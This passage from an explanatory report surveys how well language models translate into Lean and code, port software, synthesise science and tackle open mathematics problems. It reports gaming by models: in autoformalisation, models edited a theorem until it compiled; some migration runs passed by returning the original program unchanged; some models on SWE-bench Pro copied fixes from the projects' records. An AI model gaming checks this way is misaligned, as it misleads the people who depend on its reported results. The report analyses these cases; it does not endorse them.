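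This suggests how a model can share features across languages and still fail to recall a fact. The layers that handle meaning are largely common to all languages, but a question first passes through early layers that are more specific to each one. In every major language, these early layers are well trained to connect the word for "small" to the shared features. But the model may know the name of a village monastery only in Serbian Cyrillic, and a Korean spelling of it consists of entirely different tokens. If the early layers don't connect the two spellings, the model can't use the Korean one to retrieve what it learned under the Serbian one. The reversal curse is a similar failure, in which the fact is in the weights but the model wasn't trained to recall it in the direction the question requires.

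Bandarkar and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. The largest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% on questions that crossed scripts and stayed at 32.7% on the rest, which closed more than a third of the gap between the two groups. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with Gemini 2.0 models, in which leaving names untranslated in the question recovered 60–70% of the loss.

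Names can't be the whole explanation. The same researchers report that models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu holy site, in almost every language, even though the name appeared only in Hindi text. These experiments also don't trace a failed answer through the network, as Lindsey and colleagues traced a successful one, so they can't rule out that a model stores some facts separately for each script.

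Models can recover some of the missing knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from about 38% when a model worked in the question's language to about 51% when it tried several routes through other languages, though some of that gain may come from making more attempts. Bajpai and colleagues add that recall without a search engine matters less now that search is easily available. A search that found both of the medical papers would remove most of the language problem, since models do well with foreign text once it is in the prompt. A model working from memory would have better odds if the Chinese paper printed the protein's name in Latin letters, as scientific papers often do.

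## Translating between natural language, code and formal proof

The evidence for shared representations covered words, short sums and the arguments of single functions. Researchers have to examine a model's output to find out whether it can translate a whole theorem or program from one notation into another. Structured languages make this easier, because a proof checker or test suite can automatically reject many wrong translations.

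Translation is a partial test of synthesis. A faithful translation adds nothing to the original, but producing one requires a model to combine knowledge from separate sources. To rewrite a theorem from a topology textbook for a proof checker, a model has to understand the theorem and know how the checker's library defines each concept in it. Allen, Stork and Groth (2023) argued in *Knowledge Engineering Using Large Language Models* that LLMs had become a general-purpose tool for this kind of work. The expert systems of the 1980s depended on specialists who wrote formal rules by hand, which made them expensive to maintain and hard to adapt.

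### From a sentence to a checked proof

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language that a proof checker can process. That language is usually Lean, which checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Its main library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that people have already formalised.

Take the statement "the sum of two odd numbers is even". A model might begin by writing the statement in Lean:

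```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n)
```

The first line introduces two integers, m and n, and assumes that both are odd. The second line gives the conclusion. Lean checks that the names exist and that the parts fit together, and it returns an error if, say, the model has misspelled "Odd".

The model then proposes a proof. In Mathlib, m is odd if m = 2a + 1 for some integer a, and a number is even if it equals r + r for some integer r. Writing n as 2b + 1, the model might try r = a + b. Lean rejects this, because m + n is 2a + 2b + 2 and r + r is only 2a + 2b. The model reads the error, changes r to a + b + 1, and submits the proof again:

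```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The two "obtain" lines introduce a and b, and "omega" is a built-in procedure for integer arithmetic. This time Lean accepts the proof, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the model had instead written this:

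```
theorem sum_even (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : Even (n + n)
```

Lean would accept a one-line proof of this too, but the theorem is now that an odd number added to itself is even. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what the author meant.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often this matters. It asked models to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled, meaning that Lean found it well-formed, and if two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. On a random sample of 59 translations by another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

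| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

(GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two rows.)

Compiler feedback increased the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, but the number accepted as faithful rose only from 45 to 127. Nearly half of the extra translations that compiled were not accepted as faithful. A model that keeps editing until the errors disappear may remove an error by changing the theorem. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations from the system with all three tools were real mistakes.

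One of these mistakes was in translating the statement that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version followed the English almost word for word. But Mathlib defines an inverse for every square matrix, which is zero when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

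That mistranslation is false, so an attempt to prove it would fail and might expose the problem. Mistranslations that are true are harder to catch, because Lean would accept a proof of them. Zhang and colleagues found that systems with only one attempt produced many translations that were true regardless of the mathematics, or true only because their assumptions could never hold.

The newest models make far fewer such errors. In a further review, Opus 5.5 and another LLM classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations from GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 as real mistakes. They attributed most of the rest to errors by the judge, GPT-5.2, and others to textbook statements that were false or unclear. We would expect this pattern when a translator improves and its judge does not. If a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of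 the translations are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% are bad. The newer models' true success rate is therefore probably higher than 83%. However, Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen these public textbooks in training.

A model that has seen a problem before might also reproduce the familiar version and ignore a change in the wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes a good test for this, which is to change one number in a problem and check whether the Lean version changes with it.

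Researchers who need reliable formal statements still have people check them. In *MathAdv* (2026), an LLM drafts each statement and Lean checks the syntax. A second LLM and a human expert then compare the statement's meaning with the original and send any discrepancy back for correction. Another expert reviews the statements that pass. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the statements that Lean accepted as well-formed failed the check of meaning.

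*Lean-GAP* adds that formalising a whole textbook or research project is harder than formalising separate statements, because the parts depend on one another and must stay consistent. If a model gets a definition slightly wrong in the first chapter, every later theorem that uses it may have a valid proof but differ in meaning from the theorem in the textbook.

### Database queries that run but answer another question

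Database queries have the same weakness. Suppose a shop's manager asks the earlier question about which customers ordered twice in March. Ana placed two orders and cancelled one. Ben placed a single order for two items. Cleo placed two orders for one item each and cancelled neither. A model could write a query that counts cancelled orders and so includes Ana, one that counts items and so includes Ben, or one that returns only Cleo. The database would run any of them without an error.

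| What the query counts | Customers it returns |
|---|---|
| Orders | Ana and Cleo |
| Orders that were not cancelled | Cleo |
| Rows, after joining each order to the items in it | Ana, Ben and Cleo |

The first two are reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. The third is a mistake, because joining the tables gives Ben's order one row for each item, and the query counts those rows as separate orders. Counting distinct order numbers would avoid this. The manager sees only a list of names, so has no way to notice the error.

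A test of this skill can run the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compare the results. If every order in the test database contains one item, the third query gives the same result as the first and passes. If the reference query excludes cancelled orders but the question didn't mention them, a model that sensibly counts all orders fails. A score can therefore be too high or too low even though the comparison is exact.

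### The Bun port

The best-known code translation of 2026 is a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used LLM agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He wanted to leave Zig because it relies on programmers to release memory correctly, and mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

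Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 working at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

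None of the first complete draft worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then repaired the program until it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. Sumner monitored the agents and read much of the code. When he found a problem, he usually had Claude change the workflow that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand. At public prices, the computing would have cost around $165,000.

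The team later found 19 regressions, or things that the port had broken. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means different things. For example, one line of Zig added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks that a condition holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler deletes from finished releases, so those releases never added the file. The line still worked in the developers' test builds, which kept the assertion.

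This account is good evidence that such a port is possible, and some of the support comes from outside the team. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and is openly hostile to Sumner, admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that he had not thought the technology could do it. The hosting service Prisma ran the same memory test on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version's stayed below 120 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Bun (2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on 20 August.

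However, one success reported by the person responsible for it can't show how often such projects succeed, because people seldom publish the ports they abandon. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is only a judgement, since nobody did the work by hand for comparison. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. The count of 19 regressions includes only those people had found by July.

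Kelley also doubts that tests which missed so many bugs in the old code can be trusted to catch mistakes in a million new lines. This is a fair objection to treating a passed test suite as proof, though Sumner also relied on the compiler, the reviewing agents and his own reading. Kelley adds that the techniques that made the new version faster and smaller were already available in Zig. Sumner partly agrees about size, crediting some of the reduction to separate work after the port. The speed and size gains are therefore weaker evidence for the translation than the tests are.

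Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* identifies three things the rewrite depended on: a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing whether it would work. Many software projects have none of these.

### Controlled tests of code migration

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a supervising engineer. The agents were given 20 open-source projects to move to another language, framework, platform or build system. Eight models, each working at one or more effort settings, produced 520 runs. The researchers checked that the migration had happened, then ran hidden tests recorded from the original program. Finally, six other agents spent up to an hour each looking for remaining differences in behaviour.

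Only 28 of the 520 runs passed all three stages, and only 4 of the 182 runs that involved changing the programming language did. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, succeeded on 5 of the 20 projects.

| | Bun port | Language changes in *SWE Refactor Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the original | 535,496 lines | 4,400 to 39,800 lines |
| Time | 11 days | Limit of 12 to 30 hours |
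| Human help | One expert engineer | None |
| Tests used to judge the result | Available throughout | Hidden |
| Standard | Pass the existing tests | Pass every hidden test and survive six hostile reviewers |
| Result | Accepted, with 19 regressions found later | 4 of 182 runs accepted |

The two results are compatible because the conditions were so different. A migration passed the benchmark only if neither the hidden tests nor the reviewers found any difference, so Bun would have failed if they had caught even one of its 19 regressions. Many of the benchmark's failures were also narrow. Of the 340 runs that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the hidden checks, but only 26% passed them all. On one web application, four models passed all but one of the 21,769 checks. They all failed the same check, on the form of the web addresses, and the error would have broken every existing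 link. With a supervisor and a visible test, an agent could probably have fixed it fairly quickly.

The hostile reviewers still found differences between the original and translated programs in 60 of the 88 migrations that had passed every test. For instance, one original program recognised a date and time written with a decimal comma, but its translation treated it as ordinary text.

Thirty runs had the opposite problem, passing every test without properly completing the migration. An agent that returns the original program unchanged will pass any test of behaviour. In one project, five runs translated C into Rust statement by statement and kept the original's manual memory management. Hong and colleagues counted this as a failure, because safer memory handling was the reason for the change. Sumner deliberately began with a close, mechanical translation and left most of the redesign for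 later, so the Bun port might have failed this stage as well. A test suite can't establish whether a migration is finished, because that depends on the migration's purpose.

Agents also usually fell short on two benchmarks for migrating machine-learning software. In *XStack* (2026), agents succeeded in 30 of 140 attempts to migrate a whole project, and in 44 after a second phase that gave them more detail about the experiment to reproduce. The automatic grader passed 58 of the first-phase results, but judges who examined the work rejected 28 of them. In *T2J-BENCH* (2026), which covers 63 migrations between two popular machine-learning frameworks, the best standard agent scored 0.676, while the reference solution scored 0.980. Helping an agent based on Opus 5 check its work against the original program raised its score from 0.649 to 0.723.

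### Faults in the coding benchmarks

Tests of code are also code, and people can write them badly. For about 18 months, developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems from the hot-mess experiments, to measure progress. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped using the benchmark because models had increasingly been exposed to its problems in training, and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro.

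OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in the year. On the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. A separate group of software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty, in four ways:

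- the tests demand a particular way of writing the code that the instructions never mention;
- the instructions leave out something that the tests require;
- the tests cover too little, so an incomplete solution passes;
- the instructions point towards the wrong behaviour.

A low-coverage test makes a model look better than it is, and the other three faults usually make it look worse. Their combined effect is hard to estimate, but the errors don't all lower the scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could account for some of those passes. In others, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered the original solution.

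According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models tested on SWE-bench Pro copied the fixes from the projects' own records of past changes. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings after discovering this.

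## Language models at scientific synthesis and discovery

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked a guest why models that had memorised almost everything people have written had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would spot a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints the question with a comment by the economist Alex Tabarrok. In 2023 Tabarrok had joked that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 Tabarrok was less sure, and Patel said he had received no good answers.

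People also miss connections. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that nature might do something similar. But language models are trained on far more biology than any of those farmers had read, so the comparison is only a partial defence of the models.

Gwern, in *AI Daydreaming*, answers that a chatbot works only when someone gives it a question. He proposes a background process that keeps picking pairs of stored facts and looking for a link between them, with a critic to discard the dull links. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, so if each check cost a hundredth of a cent, going through them once would cost $50 million. Gwern suggests that such systems might mainly produce private training data for cheaper models.

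### Sharing knowledge and creating it

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) distinguishes between LLMs that share knowledge and LLMs that create it. A knowledge-sharing LLM learns from human judgement, so it can bring anyone up to the level of the best expert but seldom beyond it. A knowledge-creating LLM trains against something outside human opinion, such as a verifier, and can find answers that nobody had. He calls this a continuum and thinks developers are moving along it.

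He also says the two differ in how much computing is worth using on one problem. One query can tell a user what an expert would think, and further queries on the same problem add little. When the answer is new, it may be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem. So if extra computing keeps producing better answers, the system is probably doing more than passing on what it has read.

### Answering questions from the literature

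Researchers have tested knowledge sharing most thoroughly on scientific papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced PaperQA2, an agent that searches for papers, has an LLM rank and summarise the relevant passages, and writes an answer with citations. The researchers tested it on 248 multiple-choice biology questions. Each answer was in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and the agent could reply that it had too little information.

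PaperQA2 got 66.0% of all the questions right, and human experts got 67.7%. Counting only the questions they chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the experts 73.8%. Its advantage was therefore in declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. Each answer is in a single paper, so the questions also test finding information more than combining it. In an experiment closer to synthesis, PaperQA2 looked for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict. It reported an average of 2.34 per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them.

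Asai, He and colleagues (2024) gave their system, *OpenScholar*, a library of 45 million open-access papers. Experts compared its long answers with answers written by other experts, and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when it ran on a model with 8 billion weights and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time, and it invented most of its citations. The experts liked OpenScholar's answers mainly because they covered more material, which is useful in a review but doesn't require a new conclusion.

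*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a later system by some of the researchers behind PaperQA2, alternates between reading papers and analysing data for up to 12 hours. Independent scientists checked a small sample of about 100 statements from its reports. They judged 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate, and 82.1% of those drawn from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined findings, which is the skill the synthesis claim is about.

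### Predicting the results of studies

A model can also combine knowledge without putting it into words. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this with the BrainBench benchmark in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Experts altered the results in 200 abstracts of recent papers while keeping them plausible, for example by reversing which brain region became more active. Models and neuroscientists then had to identify the original version of each abstract. The researchers took a model's choice to be the version with the lower log-loss. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%.

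The models did much worse when the researchers gave them only the sentences with the results, without the background and methods. They had evidently been using the whole description of the study and not just spotting awkward wording. Since the studies were new, this is good evidence that a model can combine patterns from many papers into a judgement that none of them contains. In a similar test on 70 American survey experiments, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the measured effects.

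However, choosing between two results is far easier than thinking of the experiment. A forecaster who always expects the usual outcome will also do well on a sample of ordinary studies, but badly on the rare study that overturns a field.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to write a proposal each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. They put all the proposals into one style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell who had written them. The 79 reviewers scored the ideas on a scale of 1 to 10. For novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility.

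The same researchers then had people carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned proposal and wrote a short paper, which others reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a person or the model. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and human ideas scored higher on many measures.

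Judging proposals by novelty evidently rewards ideas that sound fresh but don't work. The study is small and its ideas came from a 2024 model, so it is a better guide to how people should evaluate ideas than to what models can do now. In a 2026 follow-up, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si and colleagues had a program carry out the ideas and return the results to the model. Within ten rounds, the system found a training method that scored 69.4% on a reasoning task, compared with 48.0% for a standard method. Feedback from experiments had turned a weak source of ideas into a useful one, at least on problems where a computer could run and score the experiments.

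### Whether models are stuck with the typical answer

The first of these studies also had a result that receives less attention: when the researchers generated 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in a journal of business strategy, offers an explanation. Training gives the highest probabilities to what people write most often. The software that picks each token then usually discards the least likely options, which removes still more of the unusual ones. The article concludes that LLMs are excellent at stating the prevailing view of a subject but cannot currently make scientific or strategic breakthroughs.

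Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has made a similar complaint. According to Slashdot, he thinks models fill in the blanks between known facts but don't question those facts or ask something unexpected, as a revolutionary would.

The argument about frequency is right about what a model tends to produce when asked once, but weaker as an argument about what it can produce. A rare idea may consist entirely of common words, so discarding rare tokens doesn't necessarily discard rare ideas. A prompt can also make an unusual continuation likely, and a system can ask many times. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a good idea, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 5,000 have a chance of over 99%. The difficulty is then recognising a good idea among thousands of ordinary ones, which a verifier can do in some fields.

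### How search with a verifier works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system of this type. It works on programs, in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function that can run any program and return a number.
2. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. An LLM proposes changes to the code.
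4. The scoring function runs the changed program.
5. The system saves the good programs, as well as some weaker ones that work differently, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the task is to find four whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, keeping the largest number as small as possible. The starting program prints 1, 2, 4 and 8, which scores 8. The LLM changes it to print 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the verifier rejects this because 3 + 6 = 4 + 5. Another change gives 3, 5, 6 and 7. All 16 subsets now have different sums, so this program scores 7 and becomes a parent of later ones.

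Cunningham recounts that AlphaEvolve found a more efficient way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the LLM it runs on. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this case, which dated from 1969.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time. Results got worse when the LLM always started from the original program, so that improvements couldn't accumulate. They also got worse when the prompt had no background information, and when a small LLM did all the work. So the system relies on stored knowledge to make sensible proposals and on search to improve on its first guesses. The tests covered only two mathematical tasks, and they can't show what percentage of the results came from knowledge or from search,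 because each depends on the other.

The boundary can also move while a model works on a problem. In TTT-Discover, which Cunningham also cites, the model keeps training during the attempt, so the search changes the knowledge in its weights. The paper reports results for every problem attempted, in mathematics, programming and biology, and claims new records on almost all of them.

### Sixty-eight open problems

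A score is useful for finding an object, such as a set of four numbers, but most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement. The number puzzle above is a small case of the first serious problem posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved questions. The problem is how small N/2ⁿ can get, where n is how many numbers are in such a set and N is the largest of them. Powers of two give 1/2, and 3, 5, 6 and 7 give 7/16. The best general construction gave about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that the ratio could never fall below some fixed positive number, which no list of examples can settle.

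Some early claims that AI had solved Erdős problems were wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed. Finding these papers was a useful way to share existing knowledge, but OpenAI had mistaken it for a new discovery.

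By August 2026 AI systems had solved several important problems, but nobody outside the companies knew how many problems the systems had attempted or how much people had helped. Adamczewski and Bloom set up a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all unsolved at the time. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture without human help, with $300 of computing and 72 hours per attempt. They had to submit a proof or disproof that Lean accepted.

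A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets.

| Erdős problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: can N/2ⁿ get as close to zero as we like? | Yes, so the conjecture is false | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74: can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are very nearly two-colourable? | Not always, so the conjecture is false | 6 of 6 | $47 |
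| 126: do the sums of pairs from a set always involve many different primes? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548: does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: does every fraction from 1 up to 2 occur as a certain growth rate? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Including failures, these five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such breakthroughs as real but fairly uncommon. The test may understate what the models can do, because formalising a proof can take more work than finding it. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

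The experiment also provides some evidence about stored knowledge and search. All five models had the same tools and budget, but only the newest solved anything, so it must have had something the others lacked. Larger budgets and repeated attempts produced more solutions, which is what Cunningham expects of a system that creates knowledge. The models could consult 476,000 mathematics papers, but access to those papers had made no difference on a similar benchmark. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 used three different arguments, so it didn't seem to be repeating a single one it remembered.

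None of this shows how new the ideas were. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often synthesise known techniques, and that a small change in a method that everyone had overlooked may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Experts may take a long time to decide which kind of solution they have.

### The October manuscripts

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems in the set had been solved by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released publicly. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's claim that one agent, working from one prompt, produced almost every result.

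In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculate that the model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs of a kind that AlphaEvolve can't score. The results took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

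Checking has been much slower. On 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error and revised 14 others. Three is a small share of 722, but few people can have read many of the rest closely. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

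These manuscripts are hard to read. One claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve well even approximately. Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the manuscript has a Lean proof, but that apparently nobody understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, complained that the text kept citing earlier work without explaining why. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned the manuscript he tried to read.

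In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge has since found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

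In late October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean version of the proof addressed the right question. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said that completing Balaban's programme was very complex but faced no obvious obstacle, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

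Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that proof doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a chain of transformations to replace that step, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He has published only the Lean code, because a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he verified the work on his own computer and knew of at least three other checks.

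If these proofs hold up, they are strong evidence of knowledge synthesis as defined earlier, since each reaches a result that none of its sources contains. They also depended on human methods that had stalled and on a volume of work no person would have taken on. That makes Tabarrok's old joke look better than it did in early 2025. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi relays a report that two models already on sale could prove one of OpenAI's August results once somebody asked them to.

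Noticing that a result matters is another skill. OpenAI published a preprint on matrix multiplication on 24 November. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step in it might settle a different question, open since the early 1970s. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* says that OpenAI had not presented the step as a discovery. Specialists still have to confirm the result.

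### Science without an automatic check

Patel asked about medicine, where no program can confirm a cure. Cunningham thinks the need for new experiments will limit AI in some fields more than others. If a simple pattern underlies the existing data, more thinking may find it. Otherwise, somebody has to collect more data.

Even in AI research, where agents can run many of the experiments themselves, they have trouble judging the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard to please about their own subject. But the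 failure fits the pattern in the idea studies and in *Kosmos*, where systems did well at defined tasks and worse at deciding what the findings amounted to.

The closest recent case to Patel's example is in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A Copenhagen research group replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Claude may still have contributed a connection that the group had missed. To find out, outsiders would need a dated record of what the group knew and what it told the model, and an experiment in which a model without those findings attempts the same problem.

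## Trials at work and data on use, output and jobs

Randomised trials are the best direct evidence on the impact claim for showing cause, because they assign access to AI at random. But they tend to be small, and the tools they test soon go out of date. Company records and national statistics cover far more people but leave more room for other explanations of any changes they show.

### Programmers who felt faster

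Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then calculated

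S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Several features of the setting probably contributed to the slowdown. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and said that it lacked the knowledge people pick up by working on a project. Nobody had written that knowledge down, so a model can't have compressed it.

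An earlier trial with 96 engineers at Google had the opposite result. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. The researchers had set the task, so the engineers had less of an advantage over the AI than people working on their own projects.

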